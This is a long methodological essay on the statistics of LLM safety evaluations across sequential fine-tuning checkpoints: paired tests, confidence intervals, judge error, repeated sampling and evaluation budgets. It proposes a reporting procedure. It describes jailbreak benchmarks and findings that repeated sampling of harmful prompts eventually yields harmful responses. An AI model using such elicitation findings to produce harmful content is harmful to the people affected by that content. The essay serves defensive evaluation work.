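The calculation so far treats the two sets of responses as unrelated. The standard paired test for yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the checkpoints differ. If b prompts got a harmful response from the first checkpoint alone and c from the second alone, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c),

which exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when the checkpoints have the same true ASR.

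For example, if one checkpoint gives 24 harmful responses to 240 prompts and another gives 38, their ASRs are 10.0% and 15.8%, and an unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.057. If both complied with the same 18 prompts, then only the first complied with 6 others (b) and only the second with 20 others (c), and McNemar's test gives 0.006. The exact version, which is better for small counts, gives 0.009. If they had only four prompts in common, b would be 20 and c would be 34, and McNemar's test would give 0.057, the same as the unpaired test, because four is about the overlap expected by chance.

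Miller expresses the same gain through the correlation r between the two models' scores:

paired SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂).

The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5, about the middle of the range in Miller's illustrative examples. At that correlation, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference by around 30%, as much as doubling the number of prompts would, without adding any prompts. Scores from neighboring checkpoints in one training run may well be more strongly correlated than that, unless the stage between them changed the model drastically.

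A reader can't do this calculation from two printed ASRs. The calculation requires the results for each prompt, or at least the numbers b and c.

### Prompts that repeat each other

Two prompts that ask for nearly the same thing don't provide twice as much information as one. *The Instability of Safety* dropped AdvBench prompts whose text was almost identical to an earlier one, which left 491 of 520 and raised the smallest detectable difference only from 5.8 to 6.0 points. But comparing the text can't catch two requests for the same thing in different words. Earlier researchers who wanted a version of AdvBench without duplicates made the commonly used subset, which has only 50 of the 520 prompts.

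If prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the effective number of prompts is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

If AdvBench consisted of 130 groups of four prompts with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, its 520 prompts would carry as much information as 208 independent ones, and the smallest detectable difference would be 9.7 points. The grouping and correlation are invented, but Miller gives a real example from a mathematics benchmark with 250 problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. A safety team that translates its prompts to get a bigger benchmark should expect a similar loss.

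Even a correlation of 0.1 between results within SORRY-Bench's 44 risk categories would reduce its 440 prompts to an effective sample size of 232. This reduction applies if a team wants to generalize to other kinds of harm, because it has only 44 kinds to go on, but not if it cares only about these 44. In a comparison of checkpoints, the correlation should be between changes in results from one checkpoint to the next. It would be high if fine-tuning made a model start answering all the fraud requests.

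### No harmful responses in 100

A checkpoint that refuses all 100 prompts could still have a true ASR of about 3%. At that rate, the probability of 100 safe responses in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, just below the 5% threshold for ruling the rate out. After n responses, all safe, the highest plausible ASR is about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 prompts and 0.6% for 520.

The ordinary interval, p ± 1.96 × SE, has zero width when the measured rate is zero, because its standard error is calculated from that rate. When the rate is slightly above zero, the interval is symmetric, but the plausible range should extend further up than down because harmful counts can't fall below zero and can easily come out high.

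The Wilson interval avoids this by starting from the possible true rates. It includes every rate p for which the measured rate p̂ would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Harmful responses out of 100 | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
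|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |

(The upper limit in the first row is 3.7% instead of 3% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side.)

If a fairly safe model has a true ASR of 2%, 13% of tests with 100 prompts will produce no harmful responses. In those tests, the ordinary interval has zero width and misses the true rate. By direct calculation, the ordinary 95% interval contains the true rate in only 87% of all such 100-prompt tests, while the Wilson interval contains it in 95%.

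### Miller against Bowyer and colleagues

Miller recommends the ordinary interval for language model evaluations generally. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many benchmarks are too small for this interval. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The ordinary 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

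Both papers recommend error bars on every score, favor paired comparisons, and warn about questions that come in groups. They disagree about benchmarks with a few hundred questions or fewer. Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary in ordinary cases because the central limit theorem already covers them, and applies the theorem's formula to a 164-question coding benchmark in an illustrative table. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrapping failed about as badly as the formula. Miller's correction for grouped questions also gave intervals that were too narrow when the sample was small.

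Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The simplest Bayesian method treats all true rates as equally likely before the test. After h harmful responses to n prompts, the true rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + h and 1 + n − h, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 0 out of 100, it runs from 0.03% to 3.6%, almost the same as Wilson. The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one checkpoint is worse than another. In the earlier example, the checkpoint with 38 harmful responses is worse than the one with 24 with a probability of about 97%, if the two are treated as separate tests.

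For safety scores, Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument. A model that scores around 85% on a 164-question coding benchmark has about 25 failures, but a well-aligned model might give only two or three harmful responses to several hundred prompts. The number of harmful responses matters more than the number of prompts, so a test with 500 prompts and a true ASR of 0.4% is about as unreliable as one with 100 prompts and a true ASR of 2%. Their simulation probably understates the problem for safe models, because it includes many success rates near 50%, where the ordinary interval works well.

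Miller's advice is still useful for planning. In a worked example, Miller concludes that a new benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference between models. The formula above gives about 890 questions for yes-or-no ASRs of 10% and 13% with a correlation of 0.5.

### Are 200 prompts enough?

Huang and colleagues built GuidedBench, a 200-question benchmark for comparing jailbreak methods. When they resampled their results, the 95% interval for a method's score was 6.21 points wide on average. They argue that 200 questions give over 90% power to detect differences between methods, since these usually exceed 10 points.

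Their arithmetic is correct for their own scoring, which gives partial credit. Each question has a checklist of things a harmful answer would contain, averaging 4.3 items, and a response's score is the share it includes. These scores vary less than yes-or-no labels. The next table compares the power of an unpaired test on 200 prompts under both kinds of scoring, using the average interval width for GuidedBench and a starting ASR of 10% for yes-or-no labels.

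| True difference | Power with GuidedBench scores | Power with yes-or-no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 99% | 81% |
| 5 points | 61% | 33% |
| 3 points | 27% | 15% |

Two hundred prompts are enough to tell very different jailbreak methods apart, but too few for most comparisons between training stages or between two defenses that differ by a few points.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the interval narrows more and more slowly as the benchmark grows. Each doubling cuts the width by 29% at any size, so this slowdown can't identify a natural stopping point. The right size depends on the difference the team needs to detect. Results for single topics need particular care because several GuidedBench topics have only four questions. If a model refuses all four, the Wilson interval for that topic still goes up to 49%.

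### One response per prompt

Most benchmarks record one response per prompt, but a model may respond differently on another attempt. *The Instability of Safety* measured how often this happens in four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses.

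For Llama 3.1 8B, across all temperatures, the label of a single response differed from the majority label of the 20 responses for 7.5% of prompts. When the study compared single responses only with others at the same temperature, the disagreement was 1.3% at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, and 9.7% at temperature 1.0.

The instability was concentrated in prompts about copyright. Of these 112 prompts, 89% were unstable by the study's definition, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. This is a good reason to leave copyright questions out of a safety comparison, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did.

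The study recommends taking several responses per prompt, with majority voting for important decisions. But voting is a poor way to measure attack success rate (ASR). It would count a prompt as safe if 8 of 20 responses were harmful, even though the model complies 40% of the time. Averaging the responses preserves that rate. A single response per prompt also gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate, but a noisier one.

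Miller advises against testing at temperature zero to remove noise unless people will use the model at that setting. In one of Miller's examples, a model's probability of success on yes-or-no questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every probability becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. The total variance of a test that samples one answer per question stays the same. The score is more repeatable on the same questions but no better at predicting performance on new ones.

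### More responses or more prompts

With K responses to each of n prompts, the variance of the measured ASR is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the variance from randomness in the responses, while adding prompts also reduces the variance from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, no number of answers could bring it below about 6.6 points. Using ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would lower it to 4.2 points.

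Extra responses usually help even less with safety prompts, because a model refuses most such prompts every time. For example, if a model always refuses 85% of the prompts on a list, always complies with 5% and complies half the time with the remaining 10%, its ASR is 10%, and collecting ten responses per prompt instead of one would reduce the standard error by only 13%. But if the claim is only about that particular list, such as that one checkpoint does worse on HarmBench than another, the variance between prompts does not add to the error, and extra responses reduce all the sampling error that remains.

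*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled 100 responses per prompt from one model and found that 5.5% failed at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A longer paper on the same method, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), counts gibberish as a failure too, so its failure rates aren't attack success rates. It tested four models on about 90 prompts, first with 3 responses per prompt at temperature zero and then with 20 to 100 responses per prompt at three temperatures. Models with similar scores in the first test could have quite different failure rates in the second.

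A benchmark that samples many responses from a few prompts can seem more precise than it is. If 6% of 9,000 responses fail, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.25 points. But if those 9,000 responses come from 90 prompts that each always fail or never fail, the standard error for any claim about harmful requests in general is 2.5 points. Broadwater warns that intervals may also be too narrow if repeated responses aren't independent, for instance because of how a provider serves the model, but the small number of prompts is probably the bigger limitation.

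Sampling many responses to the same prompt measures the risk from someone who keeps asking, which testing new prompts can't do. The risk adds up with each attempt, as it does for an attacker who keeps retraining a model. A prompt that gets a harmful response 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 1,000 independent attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested this with 313 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark and 10,000 responses to each at temperature 1.0. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one harmful response.

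| Model | One response, temperature zero | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look identical in the first column, but with many attempts the Llama model gave harmful responses to more of the prompts. The single-response test could hardly have separated them, or even the bottom four models, which each gave harmful responses to between one and five prompts on that test.

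The second column also depends on an extremely accurate judge. If a judge wrongly labels one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of safe prompts will appear to fail at least once in 10,000 attempts. Olmo's low figure of 17.9% suggests that this judge does better, since even if every one of those failures were a false alarm, the false alarm rate on Olmo's responses would be only about one in 50,000. The rate could differ for the other models, which may word their refusals differently.

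### The same responses under different judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each, without changing the wording. They scored the results in several ways and counted a request as a success if any of its 100 responses passed.

| Method of judging | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| No standard refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
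| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

With only one response per request, all three automated methods gave an attack success rate of 0%. Repeated sampling therefore explains the rise from 0% to 50% under the strictest automated method, and the choice of judge explains the gap between 50% and 100%. The phrase check counted any response without words like "I cannot" as a success, even if the text was incoherent. With 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from 37% to 63%, which is wide compared with the difference between the Qwen judge and the human reader.

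Judges differ in more than strictness. In other tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the classifier found far more successes than the Qwen judge for one set of altered prompts (94 of 150 versus 4) and far fewer for another (0 of 150 versus 56). Adjusting a single threshold therefore could not make the two judges agree.

*The Instability of Safety* compared two judges on the same 35,005 responses from Llama and Qwen models. They agreed on 89.1% of the labels, but most of those were obvious refusals. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6% of the responses as compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 8.3%. Of the responses that at least one judge labeled as compliance, both did so for only 41%. If partial answers also count as harmful, the rates rise to 13.0% and 19.6%. The attack success rate for the same responses can therefore range from 5.6% to 19.6%, depending on the judge and the definition of success.

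A judge may give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that randomness in the judge could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 54 points, although they used only ten prompts and a rule that required ten harmful verdicts in a row.

### When the writing style changes between checkpoints

If a judge correctly flags a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

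measured ASR = s × (true ASR) + f × (1 − true ASR).

When s and f are the same for both checkpoints, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true difference, so the judge understates the difference but preserves its direction.

That protection disappears if the judge's error rates change between checkpoints. With s = 90%, f = 2% and a true ASR of 10%, the measured ASR is 10.8%. If fine-tuning changes only how the model words its refusals, and the judge now wrongly flags 8% of safe responses, the measured ASR rises to 16.2% even though the true ASR is still 10%. With 1,200 prompts, this false rise would be highly statistically significant, and adding more prompts would make it more so.

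Fine-tuning often changes a model's writing style. A model trained on reading comprehension starts to answer in a few words, and one trained on code may answer in code. If a refusal no longer uses the standard phrases, a phrase check counts it as a successful attack. A judge may also decide that a one-line harmful answer has too little detail to count as real help. Since most responses from an aligned model are safe, new errors on safe responses distort the measured attack success rate (ASR) the most. At a true ASR of 10%, each one-point rise in the false positive rate f adds 0.9 points to the measured ASR, while each one-point drop in sensitivity s subtracts only 0.1.

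Some direct evidence indicates that judges react to style. Huang and colleagues describe a sarcastic response that gave harmful information but was labeled harmless by three existing judging systems. In *The Instability of Safety*, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes gave different labels to identical copies of a response. Among prompts whose five temperature-zero responses were identical, the labels differed for 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge may be much less reliable on one model's writing than on another's. None of these tests compared successive checkpoints of a single model, so the size of the effect across training stages is unknown.

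In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, ASR fell after a final stage of code training. This could also be because the judge recognized harmful prose better than harmful code. Reading a sample of the released responses from before and after that stage would help determine whether this happened.

Hand labels for each checkpoint also make a correction possible:

corrected ASR = (measured ASR − f)/(s − f).

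The correction can be large. In Chang and colleagues' study, human labels cut the average non-refusal rate nearly in half. But s and f are estimated from small samples. If someone reads 100 responses that the judge labeled safe and finds no mistakes, as many as 3% of such responses could still be harmful. For a checkpoint with a measured ASR of 10%, these missed responses could account for another 2.7 points.

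## A procedure for reporting sequential fine-tuning evaluations

A small test, an unreliable judge or a single training run can each produce a misleading safety score. A team can't fix most of these problems after training, so it has to plan the evaluation beforehand. Researchers have published useful advice on how to do this, mostly from studies of a single round of fine-tuning.

### Advice from studies of one fine-tuning round

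Fraser and colleagues ask researchers to change only one variable at a time. This is hard when two datasets differ in size, because training on each for the same number of epochs results in different numbers of training steps. A difference in safety could then come from the content or from the amount of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had a similar problem because their replay runs made 1,032 weight updates per stage and their plain runs made only 936. They repeated the plain training on three orderings with the replay runs' schedule and batching. Average ASR changed by at most 3.3 points, which is small compared with the effects of replay.

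Fraser and colleagues also recommend repeated runs despite the resources they require, and they ask reviewers to weigh the value of one run on each of five models against five runs on one model. They recommend testing all the generation settings users can choose, including extreme combinations, and grading how harmful each response is. In one example, two fine-tuned models both complied with a request for insults, so an attack success rate would count their responses equally, but a toxicity classifier scored one response at 0.04 and the other at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

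### Fine-tuning with a goal

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian group, later argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety comparisons mean little when researchers choose their training settings arbitrarily. They give the example of two well-known defenses, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA. The papers that introduced them differ in the layers trained, the training settings, the harmful questions and the judges, so readers can't compare the results. In practice, people fine-tune a model for a task and keep the checkpoint that performs best on it. The team proposes choosing settings the same way and comparing safety at the chosen checkpoint.

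They fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings and five epochs each, producing 400 checkpoints. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check: school mathematics, science questions with reasoning, multiple-choice science (ARC), and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). The fifth was Alpaca. Each checkpoint responded to 1,840 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the responses were harmful, and SORRY-Bench's own judge checked whether the Alpaca models had complied.

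The team also applied SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning when they deviate too far from the direction of the original safety training. The table shows four of the 16 combinations of model and checkable task. Each entry gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful responses, both in percent.

| Model and task | Starting model | Most accurate LoRA checkpoint | Most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint |
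|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, science with reasoning | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-8B, mathematics | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Llama-1B, true or false | 42.1 / 9.4 | 87.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 17.1 |
| Qwen-4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 85.9 / 5.8 |

SafeLoRA made both numbers worse in the first row, improved both in the second and had almost no effect on safety in the third. A study that tested only one of these combinations could have reached any of these conclusions, depending on which one it chose.

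The 48.7% in the last row probably doesn't reflect a real loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, models often responded to harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard labeled many of these fragments unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely another language model finds the text, because high values suggest incoherent responses. Bach's team used the same judge after multiple-choice and short-answer tasks, so some of the responses it labeled harmful may also have been fragments.

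The measured change in safety also depended on the prompts. After training on mathematics, Llama-8B was safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on one of the BeaverTails sets.

Harmfulness generally rose in the first and second epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. The most accurate checkpoint was usually the last one, so choosing by accuracy tended to skip the least safe epochs. That is a fair way to compare methods for people who train to the end. But someone who stops after two epochs to save money gets a less safe model, and needs to see that checkpoint's score as well. In the runs by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness rose or stayed level with further epochs instead of falling.

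### Eight steps

Published advice covers some of what a sequence of stages requires. The other steps follow from the evidence on averages, seeds and test sizes.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and the checkpoints it exposes | Inferred from the ways intermediate checkpoints reach users |
| 2. Fix the orderings, seeds, prompts, settings and judge before training | Published advice on generation settings (Fraser and colleagues); the rest inferred |
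| 3. Test the starting model and every stage | Published advice for task accuracy (De Lange and colleagues); extended to safety by inference |
| 4. Publish the full grid with counts | Inferred, because readers can't recover the cells from an average |
| 5. Report the mean, final and worst scores side by side, with separate stage and seed spreads | Inferred |
| 6. Retest the worst cell on fresh prompts | Inferred from statistical work on selected maximums |
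| 7. Report over-refusal, task performance and coherence at the same checkpoints | Published advice on task performance and coherence (Vishnubhotla and colleagues); over-refusal at every stage inferred |
| 8. State the minimum detectable difference | Miller's advice for planning a test; printing it with the results is inferred |

In an invented example, a company is choosing between two methods for training a model on four tasks in turn. Method A has average ASRs of 4%, 5%, 38% and 5% after the four stages, and method B has 14%, 15%, 16% and 15%. Their overall means are 13% and 15%, so reporting only the mean would favor A.

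### Before training

The company plans to release the last checkpoint, but it also exposes the other checkpoints by letting customers start their own fine-tuning from any of the four.

The team commits to one task order, which the product requires, and three seeds per method. It chooses 200 plain harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous, and sets aside another 200 harmful requests for retests. It tests at customers' default temperature, with one response per prompt. It also records the judge's exact version and the conditions for discarding a training run.

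The 200 requests should differ in substance, not just in wording. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this with families of mathematics problems, each built from one original question. The score's standard deviation was 2.6 points with 100 problems from 100 originals, but 9.1 points with ten versions of each of ten originals.

Outside events can force a team to change its evaluation plan. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign text, almost certainly because of one SORRY-Bench category. They dropped that category's ten questions, disclosed the change, and marked which results used the shorter list. A team that changes its prompts or judge partway through should also disclose the change and mark which results used the new version, and preferably rerun the earlier checkpoints with it.

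### The finished grid

The team trains all six sequences and tests the starting model and every stage. The grid below gives the number of harmful responses out of 200 for each seed. The other columns are percentages averaged over seeds. Task accuracy covers the tasks learned so far.

| Stage | A: harmful responses, seeds 1 to 3 | A: ASR | B: harmful responses, seeds 1 to 3 | B: ASR | Over-refusal, A / B | Task accuracy, A / B |
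|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 (one model) | 3 | 6 (same model) | 3 | 12 / 12 | – |
| 1 | 7, 8, 9 | 4 | 25, 31, 28 | 14 | 10 / 13 | 71 / 70 |
| 2 | 11, 9, 10 | 5 | 28, 32, 30 | 15 | 9 / 14 | 70 / 69 |
| 3 | 82, 70, 76 | 38 | 30, 35, 31 | 16 | 4 / 14 | 70 / 69 |
| 4 | 10, 12, 8 | 5 | 27, 32, 31 | 15 | 8 / 13 | 71 / 70 |

A grid like this takes half a page, and readers can calculate any summary they want from it. One precedent from outside safety is *Budget Internalization* (2026), a study of how models reason under a length limit. It trained 18 models and gives every seed its own row in two tables, one for the checkpoints that scored best on validation data and the other for the checkpoints at a fixed final step. Readers can therefore see that the main result doesn't depend on how checkpoints were chosen.

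The grid needs the over-refusal and task columns because neither measure can replace the other. In the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every training method, while average over-refusal on the hard prompts ranged from 3.9% to 66.4%.

In the invented grid, over-refusal under A drops to 4% at the stage where ASR jumps to 38%, and both move back at the next stage. Task accuracy hardly changes. This pattern suggests that the model stopped refusing and then started again, not that the judge misread its answers. Reading about 50 responses from each side of the jump would help confirm this.

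*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, pairs each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin so that inability doesn't count as safety. Its adjusted attack success rate counts only the risky tasks whose twins the agent completed in all four attempts. The same idea could work for a training sequence, but the eligible tasks would change from stage to stage, so the team would have to report the number of eligible tasks next to each score.

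### The summary table and two sentences

To condense the grid, the team next retests each method's worst cell on the 200 prompts it had set aside. Both worst cells are at stage 3, with the first seed for A and the second seed for B.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 12 cells | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Final stage, mean of three seeds | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Worst stage, mean of three seeds | 38.0% | 16.0% |
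| Worst single cell | 41.0% | 17.5% |
| Same checkpoint on fresh prompts (95% interval) | 39.0% (32.5 to 45.9) | 15.5% (11.1 to 21.2) |
| Standard deviation between stages | 16.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Standard deviation between seeds, stages 1 to 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 3.0, 1.0 points | 1.5, 1.0, 1.3, 1.3 points |
| Smallest rise detectable between two checkpoints | 5.4 points from 5% | 7.8 points from 15% |

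The separate spreads show that A's problem comes from a stage rather than an unlucky seed, since it appears in all three runs. None of the spreads between seeds is larger than the standard error of one cell (1.4 to 3.4 points), so this test can't distinguish seed effects from sampling noise. With only three seeds, the true spread at A's third stage could be as high as 19 points.

The detectable differences assume that the team compares checkpoints prompt by prompt and that the checkpoints' results have a correlation of 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides some support for that figure. Across many pairs of models with similar scores, the standard error of the difference was about the same as that of one model's score. In the formula for paired comparisons, the two are equal only when the correlation is 0.5. Wang's data come from tests of correctness rather than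 safety, so a team should calculate the correlation from its own responses once it has them.

The 2-point gap between the means is weak evidence that the methods differ. A t-test on the three seed averages for each method gives a p-value of about 0.09, even ignoring uncertainty from the choice of the 200 prompts. The 10-point gap at the final stage and the 22-point gap at the third stage are far too large to be due to chance.

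The team could put all of this in two sentences:

> The starting model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3%. Method A ended at 5% but reached 38% after stage 3 (41% in the worst run, 39% when retested). Method B stayed between 14% and 16% at every stage (17.5% in the worst run, 15.5% when retested). Their mean ASRs, 13% for A and 15% for B, are too close to separate with three seeds, one task order and 200 prompts. Over-refusal was 4% to 10% for A and 13% to 14% for B, and task accuracy was about equal.

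The best choice now depends on which checkpoints the company releases. If it releases only the last one, A is clearly safer. If customers can start from any stage, B is safer in the worst case, though the company might do even better by using A and withholding the third checkpoint.

The mean remains useful for comparing training methods. Wang compared two training runs on a coding benchmark. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5, making it much clearer which run was better overall.

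### Dividing a fixed budget

The example requires 24 rounds of fine-tuning (two methods, three seeds and four stages) and 10,400 responses, including those for the harmless prompts and the retests. A team that cannot afford all of this has to decide what to cut.

For one stage, with S seeds, n prompts and k responses per prompt from each model, the variance of the average ASR is roughly

V(seed)/S + V(prompt)/n + V(response)/(S × n × k),

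if the same prompts are hard for every seed. Suppose that the seed has a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the model is the one from the earlier example, with an ASR of 10% and inconsistent responses to a tenth of the prompts. The table divides 600 responses in several ways. The last column is for the difference between two methods tested on the same prompts, in the best case where the hard prompts are the same for both and their effect cancels out.

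| Seeds × prompts × responses | Standard error of one method's ASR | Standard error of the difference between two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 × 1 | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 × 200 × 3 | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 × 200 × 1 | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 3 × 50 × 4 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 6 × 100 × 1 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |

Three seeds with 200 prompts do well in both columns. With one seed per method, the standard error of the difference can't fall below 2.8 points no matter how many prompts the team adds, so the minimum detectable difference stays at about 8 points. A team making a claim about a method should therefore add seeds first. A company that wants to describe one finished model doesn't need more seeds and should add prompts instead.

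Extra responses to the same prompts are usually the lowest priority. *The Instability of Safety* recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones, but this is to label each prompt reliably, not to estimate an average precisely. Extra responses can be more useful in paired comparisons. On a 164-question coding benchmark, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and that also averaging many responses lowers it to between 2 and 4.

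A team can also repeat only some of the prompts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, ran 880 coding tasks once each and repeated a random 220, with all the runs chosen in advance. When the repeats mostly agree, their method can justify a narrower confidence interval. It beat uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with intervals 30.6% narrower at the median for the same number of responses. Most refusals are stable, so the method might suit safety tests well. But its interval covers only the score on the chosen tasks, and a claim about harmful requests in general needs a wider interval.

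Several other proposals have a catch for this kind of study:

- *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible. Giving each of the three seeds its own 200 prompts would lower the standard error of one method's ASR from 2.2 to 1.7 points, but the spread between seeds would then include differences between the lists.
- *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the results so far to choose which prompt to sample next. On JailbreakBench, its method needed a budget of four responses per prompt before it had tried every prompt once.
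- *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot to estimate each source of variance before dividing the budget. Pilots can be expensive. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the pilot took 2,560 model calls and a full evaluation only 1,600, so it paid off only if a team reused the estimates. A sequence with 24 cells gives plenty of opportunity for that.

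None of these methods reduces errors that come from the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that when judges favor particular systems, only adding judges, not test items, reduces the resulting error. Having a second judge label a sample from every stage, or having people read some of the responses, is probably more useful than going from 200 prompts to 300.

Skipping stages is the worst way to save money when looking for the worst checkpoint, because the skipped stage may contain it. Without stage 3, for example, method A would have a mean of 4.7% and a worst stage of 5%.

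### Checkpoints that nobody will release

A developer may object that a bad intermediate checkpoint is irrelevant, or that publishing its score would make a safe product look dangerous. The objection is reasonable if the developer deletes the checkpoint. The solution is to calculate the headline worst score over exposed checkpoints only and mark the others in the grid as unreleased. The developer of method A could then report an ASR of 5% for its released model and 38% for an unreleased checkpoint.

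The unreleased checkpoint's score still has some use. Anyone who copies the recipe may stop after the third task, and the developer's staff may later want to branch from that point. The score also shows that the final model's safety depends on the fourth stage, so a new version of the fourth dataset would require another test.

If the developer considers its training stages a trade secret, it can still report the number of checkpoints tested, the highest ASR and whether anyone outside the company had access to that checkpoint. None of this requires publishing the weights or describing the data.

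### A worst score from one faulty run

The 38% at A's third stage could be the average of very different runs. If the three seeds gave 16, 20 and 192 harmful responses, their ASRs would be 8%, 10% and 96%, which also average 38%. Saying that this stage makes models comply with 38% of harmful requests would then be misleading, because no run had a rate near 38%.

The team should report all three numbers and look for a cause. It can discard a run because of a corrupted data file or a crashed job, provided that it wrote the rule down beforehand and applies it to safe-looking runs too. It should not discard a run only because the ASR is high, since the test is meant to find such runs. The team should keep discarded runs in the grid with a note.

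If there is no obvious fault, more runs are the only way to learn how often this happens. One bad run in three is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. Five more runs without a failure would lower the upper limit to 53%, which is still high for a method that other people will use. Whatever the rate, the checkpoint with an ASR of 96% should not be shared.

### A version for small budgets

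A team that can run only one training sequence can still avoid hiding its worst checkpoint by testing the starting model and all four stages on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then retesting the worst stage on 100 new harmful prompts. This requires 1,100 responses in total. From an ASR of 5%, an unpaired test of this size can reliably detect a rise of about 12 points. It would miss many smaller real changes but easily detect a jump to 38%.

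If there is money left, the team can go back to the checkpoint before the worst stage and repeat just that stage with two new seeds. This takes two rounds of fine-tuning instead of the eight that two more full sequences would need. It shows whether the bad result returns, but doesn't include variation from the earlier stages.

With one seed, the team should limit its claims to the checkpoints it tested and not say that one training method is safer than another. If it can test only the last checkpoint, it should label the result a final-checkpoint score and list the earlier stages as untested.
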